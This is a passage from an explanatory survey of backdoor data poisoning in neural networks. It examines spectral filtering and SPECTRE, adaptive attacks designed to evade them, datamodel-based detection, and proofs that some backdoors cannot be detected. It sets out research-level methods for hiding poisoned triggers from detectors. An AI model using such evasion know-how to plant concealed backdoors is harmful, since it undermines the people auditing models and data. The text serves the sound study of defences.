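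The guarantee also concerns only the estimates of the mean and covariance, and doesn't say that the defender will catch the poison. Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, supplied a theorem that does. They assume that the clean and poisoned representations each follow a Gaussian distribution, with covariances Σ_c and Σ_p, and that after whitening the poison varies less than the clean data in every direction. In symbols, ‖Σ_c^(−1/2) Σ_p Σ_c^(−1/2)‖ ≤ ξ < 1. Let ρ = ‖Σ_c^(−1/2)Δ‖ be the distance between the two means after whitening. If

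ρ ≥ c√(log(1/ε) + ξ)

for a suitable constant c, and there are enough examples, then with a probability of at least 90% the poisoned share that survives the filter is at most a constant times ε^m. The defender's guarantee can use any power m, but a larger m requires a larger c.

As the poisoned share ε shrinks, the required distance grows more slowly in the new theorem than in Tran and colleagues' lemma. When the share falls from 10% to 0.1%, the lemma's distance, which grows as 1/√ε, becomes ten times as large, while the theorem's grows by a factor of at most 1.7. The theorem's distance is also easier to achieve, because it is measured against the clean variation along the trigger's direction rather than the largest variation in any direction. In the two-dimensional example, the shift is 6 standard deviations by the new measure and 3 by the old one.

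The proof shows that after whitening, the top direction is close to the line between the two means, as in the example. But for the 500 one-pixel images, the top direction was 36 degrees off that line, and their whitened representations varied more than the clean ones. The theorem's assumption about ξ fails in that case, although SPECTRE caught all the poison. The theorem also requires more data than the earlier guarantee, with the amount growing in proportion to d²/ε³. The theorem explains why whitening helps with rare poison, but a defender couldn't use it to certify a particular dataset.

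Wang and colleagues wanted to apply the theorem to federated learning, in which many users train a shared model without handing over their data. The filter then has to run repeatedly during training, and it misses some of the poisoned data each time. On CIFAR-10, with 15% of the users malicious, the attack succeeded 76% of the time against a version of SPECTRE, and that was the lowest rate among the nine existing defences they compared. They reduced it to 1.4% by using the filter to train a second model, stopping that model's training early, and using its answer whenever the main model predicted the target label.

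### Where whitening did not help

Hayase and colleagues' main tests all used the same target class. An appendix reports tests on nine other pairs of classes, including a version with 125 poisoned images per pair. In that version, SPECTRE caught at least 118 of the 125 in every pair when the trigger was a single pixel. They also tried a three-pixel trigger, placing only one of the pixels in each poisoned training image and all three in the test images. This splits the poison into smaller groups that shift in different directions. SPECTRE caught fewer than half of the 125 in five of the nine pairs. It caught none of the deer labelled "automobile", and the attack still worked 35% of the time after retraining. It caught one of the dogs labelled "cat", and the attack worked 67% of the time.

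They suggest this happens because the network merges the clean and poisoned representations of these pairs at an earlier layer. If so, better statistics at the chosen layer can't help, because whitening can only enlarge a difference that is still present.

Other failures are harder to explain that way. Khaddaj and colleagues ran the published SPECTRE code in six of their eight experiments, and it left the attack largely intact in most of those six. In experiment 6, which used perturbed, correctly labelled pictures, the attack still succeeded 46.8% of the time after SPECTRE, compared with 0.7% after the original filter. Qi and colleagues had a similar result on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic sign pictures. Against three attacks that were not designed to evade it, SPECTRE removed none of the poison, while the original filter removed between 71% and 98%.

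SPECTRE may have picked the wrong class in these cases. The original filter removes images from every class, so it can't miss the target class, but SPECTRE filters only the class it picks. A wrong choice would explain the removal rate of exactly zero on the traffic signs. The traffic-sign classes also differ in size, and a covariance estimated from few images is unreliable, which could give a small class a misleadingly high score. Neither paper reports which class SPECTRE chose. Applying SPECTRE to every class would avoid this risk but remove clean data from all of them. Filtering every class with the original method removed 17.8% of the clean traffic-sign images.

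## How did later attacks get past the spectral filter?

Tran and colleagues wrote in 2018 that an undetectable attack would have to rule out spectral signatures or show that training never creates them. Later researchers instead offered counterexamples, showing that an attacker who trains the network can give it a working backdoor with almost no signature. An attacker who only supplies data can come close to this on some datasets, but with a trade-off.

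### When the attacker trains the network

The spectral filter works only if the network represents poisoned and clean examples differently, as it usually does after ordinary training. Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, changed the training to prevent this. They added a small second network, called a discriminator, which estimates from a picture's learned representation whether the picture is poisoned. They then trained the main network both to give the labels the attacker wanted and to make the discriminator fail. This pushed the main network to remove any difference the discriminator could use.

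They tested this on CIFAR-10 and on the German traffic signs, with two network designs for each. Poisoned images made up 31% of the target class on CIFAR-10 and 46% on the traffic signs. With ordinary training, the filter missed at most 2.4% of the poisoned images, and the attack worked at most 1.5% of the time after retraining. With the discriminator, the filter missed 47–69% of them, and the attack still worked 90–97% of the time.

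With so much poison, the filter discards a large part of the class. Discarding the same number of images at random would have missed about 54% of the poison on CIFAR-10 and 31% on the traffic signs. On CIFAR-10, the filter missed 63% with one design and 47% with the other, so its outlier scores were close to useless. On the traffic signs it missed 69% and 54%, which is worse than chance, so the poisoned images must have tended to score lower than the clean ones.

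This attack lies outside the MIT threat model, in which the defender trains the network that supplies the representations. Tan and Shokri used ordinary poisoned data, in which each picture had a white square in the corner and a wrong label. If a defender trained a network on that data, the conditions would match their baseline test, where the filter caught nearly all the poisoned pictures. The attack endangers someone who gets a dataset and a trained network from the same supplier and uses that network to check the data.

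A later experiment supports this reading. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) describes an attacker who optimises a network so that poisoned pictures closely resemble clean ones in its learned representation. The backdoor worked 80.8% of the time, but accuracy on clean pictures was only 75.6%, low enough for a user to notice. The paper's own defence steers poisoned and clean features into separate branches of the network during training. With this defence, the backdoor's success rate fell to 1.9% and accuracy on clean pictures rose to 90.0%. The paper's explanation is that the disguise depends on the attacker's training objective and is hard to transfer to a network trained without it, though the defence presumably contributed to the drop too.

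*WaNet* includes a spectral test of its picture-warping attack, with the caveat that the test doesn't match its threat model, because the attacker also controls training. The test compared 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images with 1,172 poisoned ones along the top direction, and the two histograms could not be separated. According to the paper, this may be because a few neurons dominated the response to the trigger in earlier attacks but not in warping. The evidence is a single plot, with no count of the images removed and no retraining.

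Two groups can overlap along one direction and still be separate. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) measured ten attacks and found that images poisoned by warping formed several clusters, divided by the images' original classes. With the poison spread over several clusters, there may be no single direction for the filter to find. When Qi and colleagues carried out the warping attack through poisoned data alone, their plots showed a clear separation between poisoned and clean images, although the attack needed far more poison than their own.

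### When the attacker controls only the data

An attacker who can't control the training process has to poison the data so that ordinary training produces a backdoor without a strong signature. The attack in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* had already escaped the filter for most pairs of classes, but in that test the victim retrained only the network's last layer. Qi and colleagues looked for an attack that would work when the victim trains the whole network from scratch.

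They started from two explanations of why poisoned examples stand out. Tran and colleagues argue that the trigger has to outweigh everything else in the picture. The other explanation is that the network learns a separate rule for poisoned pictures, "trigger means bird", and does not need to connect it with what it has learned about birds and planes. Both explanations depend on the trigger reliably indicating the target label.

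Qi and colleagues made the filter unreliable by adding pictures that contain the trigger but keep their correct labels, alongside the mislabelled ones. A network that relied on the trigger alone would get these wrong, so it has to use the rest of the picture as well. This also weakens the backdoor. To compensate, they used fainter or partial triggers in the training data and the stronger, full trigger at test time. They also varied the training triggers so that the poisoned pictures would be less likely to cluster together.

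Moving the poisoned mean closer to the clean mean should help the attacker because the variance that poison adds to a class is proportional to the square of the distance between them. Halving that distance cuts the added variance to a quarter, so the direction of greatest variance is more likely to reflect a natural difference between birds.

Qi and colleagues built two attacks: Adaptive-Blend, which blends a faint image over the whole picture, and Adaptive-Patch, which uses small patches. The table gives the results of both attacks against the original filter and SPECTRE on CIFAR-10, with 150 mislabelled images, or about 3% of the target class.

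| Attack | Success before filtering | Poison removed by spectral filter | Success afterwards | Poison removed by SPECTRE | Success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patch, mislabelled | 99.9% | 98.0% | 1.3% | 100% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary blended image, mislabelled | 89.0% | 53.8% | 58.6% | 96.4% | 5.7% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 76.5% | 13.3% | 62.0% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| Adaptive-Patch | 97.5% | 10.0% | 93.1% | 0.0% | 94.8% |

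The filter removed 98% of the poison from the ordinary patch attack and 10–13% from the adaptive ones. Removing the same number of images at random would have caught about 4.5%, so the scores still helped a little in finding poisoned images. After cleaning by either method, the adaptive attacks worked 62–95% of the time.

Only part of this drop comes from the adaptive design. The spectral filter already missed nearly half of the ordinary blended images, so that attack is the fairer comparison for Adaptive-Blend. For Adaptive-Patch, Qi and colleagues ran a control with the same patches but without the correctly labelled pictures. The spectral filter removed 62.7% of the poison in that control, and SPECTRE removed 94.7%. The adaptive design clearly matters, and the difference is largest for SPECTRE.

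SPECTRE removed none of the Adaptive-Patch poison in any of the three runs. It discards 225 images per run, and picking that many at random from the target class would have removed about seven poisoned ones each time. SPECTRE therefore probably searched the wrong class, as it may have done with the traffic signs. If so, the attack defeated the step that identifies the target class, and the result is little evidence of how well SPECTRE would have separated poisoned images from clean ones within that class.

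### What the attacker gives up

Qi and colleagues tested how much hiding the poison weakens the attack by varying the number of correctly labelled pictures in Adaptive-Blend. With none, the attack worked 89.0% of the time before any defence, and SPECTRE removed 67.3% of the poison. As they added more, the attack's success rate fell to 56.5% and the share of poison SPECTRE removed fell to zero. The version in the table lies between these extremes.

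The attacker also has to get the amount of poison right. Adaptive-Blend worked 18.1% of the time with 50 mislabelled images and 58.2% of the time with 100. Both attacks became much easier to detect as the number of mislabelled images approached 1,000, because the trigger was then so common in the target class that the network learned a strong signal for it despite the correctly labelled pictures. But a small amount of poison is not enough to hide an attack. SPECTRE removed 84% of the poison from the ordinary blended attack even when there were only 50 poisoned images.

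Qi and colleagues told a linear classifier which images were poisoned and trained it to separate them from the clean ones. The two groups were much closer together than in ordinary attacks, but a difference remained. Some of it may be an artefact if the researchers measured the gap on the same images they used to fit the classifier. Each representation in this network has 64 numbers, and with 150 poisoned images, such a measurement would show a gap of roughly 0.65 standard deviations even between identical populations. A defender also wouldn't know which images were poisoned. Still, the result shows that better statistics might detect some of the difference, and Qi and colleagues left open whether an attacker who controls only the data can remove the difference entirely.

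*Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) reports a similar limit for language models that do their intermediate reasoning in vectors instead of words. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples separated triggered inputs from clean ones perfectly, even after two attempts to hide the difference. The paper also argues that if a linear last layer gives a triggered input one answer and a clean input another, their representations must differ along the direction that decides between those answers. But the spectral filter compares poisoned planes with real birds, and the backdoored network classifies all of them as birds, so this argument doesn't guarantee a difference that the filter could detect.

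### Retests on other data and networks

The original spectral filter worked better against the adaptive attacks in some of Qi and colleagues' other experiments. On a VGG network, it removed 59.3% of the poison from Adaptive-Blend and 53.3% from Adaptive-Patch. On the traffic signs, it removed 43.0% and 74.4%, but also discarded between 18% and 25% of the clean images. On MobileNet-V2, a compact network design, it removed only about 3% of the poison from each attack. SPECTRE, a newer and more complex method, removed no poison in any of these six tests.

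Tajalli and colleagues found that Adaptive-Patch depends heavily on the dataset. They poisoned 0.3% of the whole training set each time, which is 150 images on CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | Adaptive-Patch success | Adaptive-Blend success | Ordinary patch success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.2% | 87.9% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.0% | 82.0% | 99.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.3% | 81.6% | 94.0% |
| Imagenette | 0.6% | 54.4% | 86.7% |

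With 0.3% of the training set poisoned, Adaptive-Patch failed almost completely outside CIFAR-10, the dataset on which Qi and colleagues had reported their main results. When Tajalli and colleagues poisoned 5% instead, the attack's success rate rose to between 20% and 67% on the other three datasets but fell to 30.1% on CIFAR-10. The failures at 0.3% come from one training run per dataset, but the CIFAR-10 result is well supported, since the success rate never fell below 71.5% in 15 runs with three different target classes.

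Qi and colleagues got Adaptive-Patch to work 85.7% of the time on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, but only after strengthening the trigger and using more poison. The attack can therefore work on other data if someone tunes it. An attacker who only supplies data may be unable to tune it on the victim's network, and would have to tune it beforehand using similar data.

Failed attacks also complicate measurements of concealment, because a backdoor that the network never learned leaves no trace. Tajalli and colleagues use the silhouette score, which compares each example's distance from its own group with its distance from the other group. It is near 0 when the groups are mixed and near 1 when they are far apart. For poisoned training images on CIFAR-10, the score was 0.05 for Adaptive-Patch and 0.15 for Adaptive-Blend, compared with 0.36 for the ordinary patch and 0.28 for the ordinary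 blended image. Both adaptive attacks worked on this dataset, so their low scores do reflect concealment. Adaptive-Patch had the lowest average footprint in the learned representation, but only two of its eight configurations worked at least 60% of the time.

By another measure, Adaptive-Blend was no better hidden than the ordinary blended attack. The measure compares the representations of clean and triggered test images along directions that matter for classification, and it gave 2.10 for Adaptive-Blend and 2.08 for the ordinary attack. The adaptive attacks use the full trigger at test time, so it makes sense that they hide the training images better than the later inputs. A defender who monitors a model in use might catch attacks that a filter on the training data misses.

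Tajalli and colleagues also measured how much each trigger changes the picture and how far the backdoor depends on a few identifiable parts of the network. No attack left the smallest trace on both of these measures and in the learned representation. The attack that changed the picture least visibly, by slightly reducing the number of colours, left some of the strongest traces inside the network. Adaptive-Patch was inconspicuous in the learned representation but about average on the other two measures. Across all 76 configurations, attacks that changed the picture less tended, if anything, to leave larger traces in the network's weights, but the correlation was weak and its confidence interval included zero.

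Other attacks have passed the spectral filter without using Qi and colleagues' method. *CatBack* (2025), a paper on attacking models for tabular data, reports that the filter failed in more than 75% of cases and that smaller amounts of poison were harder to detect. Yang and colleagues say that examples poisoned with their faint, label-consistent pattern don't form a group distinct enough to produce a clear spectral signature.

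### Defences that survive these attacks

Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch target defences that look for separate groups in the learned representation. Qi and colleagues also tested them against other kinds of defence. Neural Cleanse, which infers a likely trigger from the trained model and then trains the model to ignore it, reduced Adaptive-Patch's success rate to 2.2%. It left Adaptive-Blend's at 72.4%, but it had also failed against the ordinary blended attack. Another defence, which retrains the model with guidance from a copy tuned on clean data, reduced the two attacks' success rates to 19.5% and 9.5%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by about ten percentage points. Both defences need a small set of clean examples.

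They also tested STRIP, a defence that checks inputs while the model is in use. It overlays other pictures on each input and flags the input if the model's answer hardly changes. With the full trigger, Adaptive-Patch worked 97.5% of the time, and STRIP caught 99.0% of the triggered inputs while wrongly flagging 10% of clean ones. A weaker trigger reduced the detection rate to 5.3%, but the attack then worked only 25.6% of the time.

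Researchers now routinely test new defences against the adaptive attacks. *TED-LaST* (2025) reports that these attacks evade both filters that measure distances in the learned representation and TED, an earlier detector based on how examples are arranged relative to their neighbours. It proposes a stronger version of TED and tests it on attacks that combine Qi and colleagues' ideas with changing target labels.

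*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) tries to separate the trigger's effect from the features that normally identify a class. If that works, mixing the trigger with ordinary features is not enough to hide it. The paper reports very good results against Adaptive-Blend and a harder, purpose-built variant whose trigger uses content from the target class.

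### Could poisoned data create an undetectable backdoor?

The attacks by Qi and colleagues defeat particular filters, but they come with no proof that they would defeat others. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to doubt that poisoned data can achieve the strongest kind of concealment. Someone who edits a model directly can add a backdoor that activates only when an input carries a valid digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. If the cryptography is sound, nobody can find that backdoor just by querying the model.

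An attacker who only supplies data can't write such a check into the model. The model has to learn the rule from labelled examples, and the paper proves that an efficient algorithm can learn any rule installed this way. In principle, a defender could therefore learn it too, but would need representative examples of the trigger. The spectral filter is meant to find those examples, so the proof doesn't help when the filter misses them.

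*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) considers an attacker who edits the model's weights. Its claim that the backdoor is undetectable assumes that a certain computational problem is hard to solve. None of the earlier data-poisoning attacks it reviews is guaranteed to evade every efficient test.

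## Can a planted trigger be told apart from an ordinary feature?

Filtering out outliers requires some idea of what ordinary data looks like. Khaddaj and colleagues at MIT, who regard a trigger as just another feature of the data, argue that nobody has such an idea for photographs.

Their argument begins with robust statistics, the field behind the spectral filter. Statisticians in this field assume that most of the data comes from a well-behaved distribution, such as one with tails no heavier than a bell curve's, and that an adversary chose the rest. A point looks suspicious if the assumed distribution would rarely produce it. Nobody has a comparable description of bird photographs. A bird with a red square in the corner is unusual, but so is a bird in a cage or a bird at night, and nobody can tell from the pixels alone which of these oddities an attacker added.

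### Hats and tennis balls

Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. Networks trained on this data were more likely to predict "cat" when the researchers added a hat to a picture of something else. The labels on the altered training pictures were still correct, and similar pictures could have appeared without tampering if enough owners had put hats on their cats. The pasted hats were only roughly realistic, but careful editing or an image generator could improve them.

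An ordinary feature can work just like a planted trigger. A network trained on the unaltered ImageNet tends to classify a picture of something else as "tennis ball" when someone adds a small tennis ball to it. Earlier researchers had found that adding antlers has the same effect for "deer" on CIFAR-10.

Such natural triggers seem to be common. According to *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), most kinds of planted backdoor have natural counterparts in networks trained only on clean data. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) describes training sets in which the trigger is an object already in the photograph. Networks trained on them responded reliably to the trigger and lost only a little accuracy on other pictures. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* warns that a detector could mistake a natural weakness in a clean model for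 a backdoor.

### Is detection impossible, or does it need an assumption?

Khaddaj and colleagues call triggers "fundamentally indistinguishable" from natural features unless one makes strong assumptions about the data. They support this with examples, not a proof. The examples do establish the narrower point that if an innocent dataset and a tampered one could contain the same pictures, nobody can tell from the pictures alone which is which. A defender may also know where the pictures came from. If all the cats in hats came from one website, that would be a good reason to distrust them. But this relies on an assumption about how attackers supply their pictures, so it fits the conclusion that every detector needs an assumption.

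Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, proved a theorem along these lines. Their detector sees the whole training set, knows exactly how clean data is distributed, and has to decide whether the set contains poison. It has to succeed for every clean distribution and every poisoned one that differs enough from it. If examples can take infinitely many forms, then for any detector there is some combination on which it does no better than a coin toss. If there are K possible examples, the training set needs at least roughly

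√(βK log(1/(2α)))

of them, where α is the error rate the defender will accept and β is the permitted overlap between the clean and poisoned distributions. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers with 256 possible values each, so K is 256 to the power of 3,072. The required size of the training set is then a number with about 3,700 digits.

Suppose that all K possible pictures are equally likely in clean data and that the attacker draws poisoned ones from a secret tenth of them. Each poisoned picture looks ordinary. Only repeated pictures could reveal the attacker's preference, and no picture would come up twice by chance in any real dataset.

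That attack would be useless, though, because it teaches the network no trigger. The theorem covers any poison that differs enough from clean data, whether or not it plants a working backdoor. It therefore need not apply to a detector that looks only for working backdoors, but such a detector has to rely on an assumption. Pichler and colleagues acknowledge that detection can succeed in specific scenarios. They also complain that almost all studies of defences test only backdoored models and don't report false alarms on clean ones.

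The tennis ball also shows that a user might be asking whether somebody tampered with the data or whether an outsider can control the model with a small addition to the input. In this case, nobody tampered with the data, yet an outsider can control the model. Deleting the pictures responsible would remove the weakness but make the network worse at recognising real tennis balls.

### What existing defences assume

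Khaddaj and colleagues classify earlier defences by their assumptions. The spectral filter, SPECTRE and activation clustering assume that poisoned and clean examples form separate groups in the learned representation, a property called latent separability. Adaptive attacks break that assumption by making the groups overlap.

Other defences rely on assumptions about the trigger's form. Neural Cleanse's method for inferring a likely trigger, for example, is based on the assumption that the trigger changes the picture only slightly. A hat changes the picture much more, but a person might still not find it suspicious.

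Jin, Sun and Rinard (2021) built a defence on the assumption that training on poisoned examples doesn't help a network classify clean ones. This is reasonable when the poisoned example is a plane labelled "bird". But a correctly labelled bird with a trigger added can still help the network recognise birds, so Khaddaj's group expected that a suitable label-consistent attack could escape this defence.

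Certified defences based on voting assume that every important feature of the clean data appears in many examples. Suppose a defender splits the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 among 250 models. An attacker who poisons 50 images can corrupt at most 50 of the models, so the attack cannot change the result if the winning class leads by more than 100 votes. But each model trains on only 200 images, about 20 per class, and may get no examples of an unusual kind of bird. Using fewer models would give each one more data, but the guarantee would cover fewer poisoned images.

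### The strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues wanted an assumption that an attacker couldn't break without weakening the attack, so they assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. A feature is any yes-or-no property of an input, such as having cat's ears or a red square. It is strong if adding one training example that has it greatly improves the network's performance on other examples that have it. Unlike grass, which is a weak feature, a rare dog breed is a strong one, because one more picture of the breed helps the network a lot with other pictures of it.

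To define this precisely, they measure a network's output on an example by its margin, which is the network's score for the example's label minus its highest score for any other label. Let g(k) be the average margin on examples with the feature when the training data contains exactly k other examples with it. The strength of the feature at k is the gain from one more:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

A trigger that works must be strong at some point. A network trained on no poisoned examples does badly on them, since the image shows a plane but the label is "bird". A network trained on all p of them does well, so g must rise steeply somewhere between 0 and p. The researchers argue that if some other feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no basis for flagging the planted one instead.

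However, this argument is not enough to establish the assumption. The assumption concerns the trigger's strength at one value of k, the number of poisoned examples in a typical random subset of the training data, and g may rise steeply at a different value. The trigger must also be stronger at that k than every other feature shared by p training examples.

A defender can't calculate g directly without knowing which examples are poisoned. Khaddaj and colleagues get around this with datamodels, which estimate how the presence of each training example changes a model's output. They train many networks on random halves of the data and record each network's margin on every example z. They then fit a linear formula,

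margin on z ≈ sum of w_z(i) over the examples i in the training subset,

where the weight w_z(i) says how much example i helps or hurts on z. For any group G of examples, the strength of whatever feature they share is then approximately

the average, over z in G, of (mean w_z(i) for i inside G − mean w_z(i) for i outside G).

The estimate subtracts the effect of non-members because every subset has the same size, so including one more member of the group means leaving out a non-member. If each member raises the margin on the other members by 0.05 on average, and each non-member raises it by 0.001, the estimated strength is 0.049.

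The defender can now look for the group whose members support one another most. Poisoned planes should form such a group, because only other pictures with the trigger can teach the network to call them birds. The researchers prove that the best group of size p is exactly the set of poisoned examples, provided that the trigger is stronger than every other feature by a wide enough margin compared with the error of the datamodels. (The printed condition is too strict by a factor of p, because the proof applies to a sum over p examples a gap that the assumption states for their average.)

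Finding the best group exactly is impractical. A commercial solver needed several days even for a simplified version, and the defender doesn't know p. Khaddaj and colleagues therefore start with a random group and repeatedly make the best swap of a member for a non-member, until no swap helps. They do this 1,000 times for each of ten group sizes, from 10 to 5,120. An example's score depends on how often it ends up in the final groups, with small groups counting more. The defender removes the examples with the highest scores and trains again.

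### Eight tests

The tests used the same eight CIFAR-10 attacks in which the spectral filter had failed against most of the mislabelled poison. For each attack, the researchers trained 100,000 networks and removed the highest-scoring 10% of the training set, or 20% in experiment 2. The table gives ranking quality as AUROC, the probability that a random poisoned example scores higher than a random clean one, so a random ranking would get 50%. As before, high poisoned accuracy is good for the defender.

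| Experiment | Ranking quality | Poisoned accuracy, no defence | After datamodel method | After Jin, Sun and Rinard's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Mislabelled | 94.3% | 19.9% | 85.1% | 86.2% |
| 2. Mislabelled, more poison | 92.3% | 12.9% | 83.1% | 85.8% |
| 3. Mislabelled | 74.4% | 49.6% | 84.1% | 85.6% |
| 4. Mislabelled, more poison | 80.2% | 10.7% | 83.7% | 85.2% |
| 5. Correct labels, perturbed pictures | 93.4% | 75.6% | 83.7% | 85.9% |
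| 6. Same, more poison | 93.2% | 41.9% | 84.8% | 86.1% |
| 7. Correct labels, unaltered pictures | 91.1% | 71.7% | 84.0% | 82.3% |
| 8. Same, more poison | 95.5% | 52.1% | 84.7% | 71.3% |

After the datamodel method was applied, no attack succeeded more than 3.6% of the time. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points, presumably because most of the images the method removed were harmless.

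The older method by Jin, Sun and Rinard did slightly better in the first six experiments and lowered clean accuracy by less than one point. It did worse in the last two, where the attacks still succeeded 9.9% and 26.1% of the time. These results only partly match the failure that Khaddaj and colleagues had predicted. The method failed on correctly labeled pictures when they were unaltered, but not when the attacker had perturbed them. A perturbed picture of a bird probably teaches a network less about real birds, so the method's assumption would still roughly hold.

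In experiment 3 the backdoor disappeared even though the ranking was mediocre. If the stated 1.5% poisoning rate means 750 images, a ranking quality of 74.4% implies that at least about 130 poisoned images stayed in the data. These were evidently too few, or too weak, to plant the backdoor again.

The researchers also checked their assumption directly. Knowing which images were poisoned, they estimated how strongly the poisoned group affects each training image and tested whether this estimate separates poisoned images from clean ones. The AUROC was at least 97% in seven of the eight experiments. This shows that the poisoned images support one another, but it doesn't rule out a natural group that does so more strongly. The lower figures for the actual scores in experiments 3 and 4 could mean that the search got stuck or found natural groups that were just as strong.

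The exception was experiment 2, with an AUROC of 60.9%. It had so much poison that even half of it planted the backdoor fully, so one more poisoned example made no difference and the trigger's strength was essentially zero. When Khaddaj and colleagues trained the networks on random subsets of 30% instead of 50%, the AUROC rose to 99.3%, and they used the smaller subsets for the result in the table. They found the problem by looking at the strength of the known trigger. A real defender couldn't do that, and would have to try several subset sizes without knowing which one was right.

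### The cost, and what a weaker trigger could do

Each new subset size requires training another 100,000 networks. With a small network that trained in about 40 seconds, this took roughly a day on 16 graphics processors. If each network took a day on one processor, it would take about 274 years of processor time. *Delta-Influence* (2024) makes the same objection to such methods and instead uses influence functions, which estimate an example's effect from a trained model's gradients without retraining. Influence functions need much less computation but are often less reliable for complex models.

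Newer methods can find poisoned examples very accurately when the defender already has an input that triggers the backdoor. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) reports near-perfect retrieval on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the training set poisoned, in a test where influence-based methods struggled. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) reports almost 100% precision for poisoned examples used to fine-tune a language model. Both methods trace the model's response to the triggering input back to the training data, which suits an investigation after an incident. The MIT methods are meant for a defender who has no such input and doesn't know whether there is a backdoor.

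An attacker who knows about the datamodel method could try to make the trigger weaker than some natural feature. Adding more poison helps, because each poisoned example can then contribute less. If a backdoor has to raise the margin on triggered pictures by 10, each of 100 poisoned examples must contribute 0.1 on average, but each of 2,500 needs to contribute only 0.004. A natural group of 2,500 similar pictures might well be stronger than that. The attacker could also add so much poison that the effect levels off, as happened by accident in experiment 2. None of the eight tests used an attack designed to evade the method.

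Khaddaj's group would reply that if a stronger natural feature exists, the attacker could have used that one. This is a fair reason not to blame the detector, but the user is still at risk because a planted trigger lets the attacker choose the label. A natural feature such as a tennis ball can only make a network predict "tennis ball". A planted trigger that works half the time can therefore do harm even if the data contains a stronger natural feature.

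### Proofs that some backdoors cannot be found

The hat and tennis ball examples don't settle whether a better detector could succeed. Cryptographers have proved that no efficient detector can in some cases, but the attackers in their proofs can do more than supply training data.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires a company to train a model for judging loan applications. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which lets it alter any application slightly so that the model approves it. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish this model from an honestly trained one.

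One of their constructions is the digital-signature backdoor, which works for any model but stays hidden only if the bank can't look inside. Another stays hidden even if the bank inspects every weight and all the training data, but it works only for special kinds of network. The main example is a network with one hidden layer of cosines, whose random weights stay fixed during training. An honest trainer draws these weights from a bell curve. The attacker draws weights that look the same, except that along one secret direction they follow an evenly spaced pattern. Adding the key to an input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign and therefore the network's answer. To detect the pattern, the bank would have to solve a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe is intractable.

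Goldwasser and colleagues name the spectral filter and SPECTRE among the methods that must fail here. The training data is clean, so these filters would have no poisoned examples to find anyway. For poisoned data, the paper cites the spectral filter as a reason to think attacks probably leave detectable traces. The paper appeared in April 2022, a month before Qi and colleagues posted their adaptive attacks.

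Several papers from 2026 try to extend the result to more realistic networks. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* points out that the 2022 proof relies on knowing the distribution of an honest trainer's weights, which nobody can write down for an ordinary trained network. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* has the same problem. It adapts the idea to modern image classifiers and reports that defences which examine the weights don't work against its backdoor, but it proves undetectability only in an idealised setting.

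*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves a stronger result for deep networks. The attacker also trains the model, but tampers only with the random numbers in the first layer. The proof requires that this layer compress the input and then stay fixed, and that later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences between inputs too much. Even a detector with unlimited computing power can barely distinguish the backdoored network from a clean one. Its advantage over guessing is at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, where n and m are the sizes of the first layer's input and output. For a hundredfold compression, this bound is about 10%.

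Adding this backdoor's secret key changes an input a lot but leaves the output almost the same, whereas other triggers change the label. A system might then treat two very different inputs as a match, for example. Every honestly trained network of this type already has such pairs of inputs, and no efficient algorithm can find them without the key. The attacker's only advantage is knowing where to find a weakness that the network would have had anyway. Bogdanov and colleagues also note that the lattice-based backdoor from 2022 is flawed because an outsider without the key can efficiently produce even stronger adversarial examples.

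### When defence is possible

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a defender who has to decide whether a particular input activates a backdoor, rather than whether the model contains one. The attacker chooses any function f from a given class, without training. An input is then picked at random as the trigger, and the attacker replaces f with another function from the class that disagrees with f on the trigger and on at most a fraction q of all inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

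The trigger must be chosen at random. If the attacker could choose it, the original and altered functions could swap roles and, as with the hats, no defender could tell which one had been altered.

A defender with unlimited computing time can almost always win if q is much smaller than 1/d, but not otherwise. Here d is the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible combination of answers. The defender collects small samples of inputs with the received function's answers, learns a new function from each sample, and takes the new functions' majority answer on the suspicious input. With about 1/(5q) inputs per sample, at least four in five samples contain no altered answer, so the majority answer mostly reflects the original function. If it differs from the received function's answer, the input is probably the trigger.

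With realistic computing time, the same method works for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn, but it isn't always the best one. For decision trees with uniformly random inputs, a defender can count how many branches the input passes through, since an unusually long path suggests a special exception. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing for the class of all reasonably small logical circuits, because the attacker can scramble the circuit to hide the exception.

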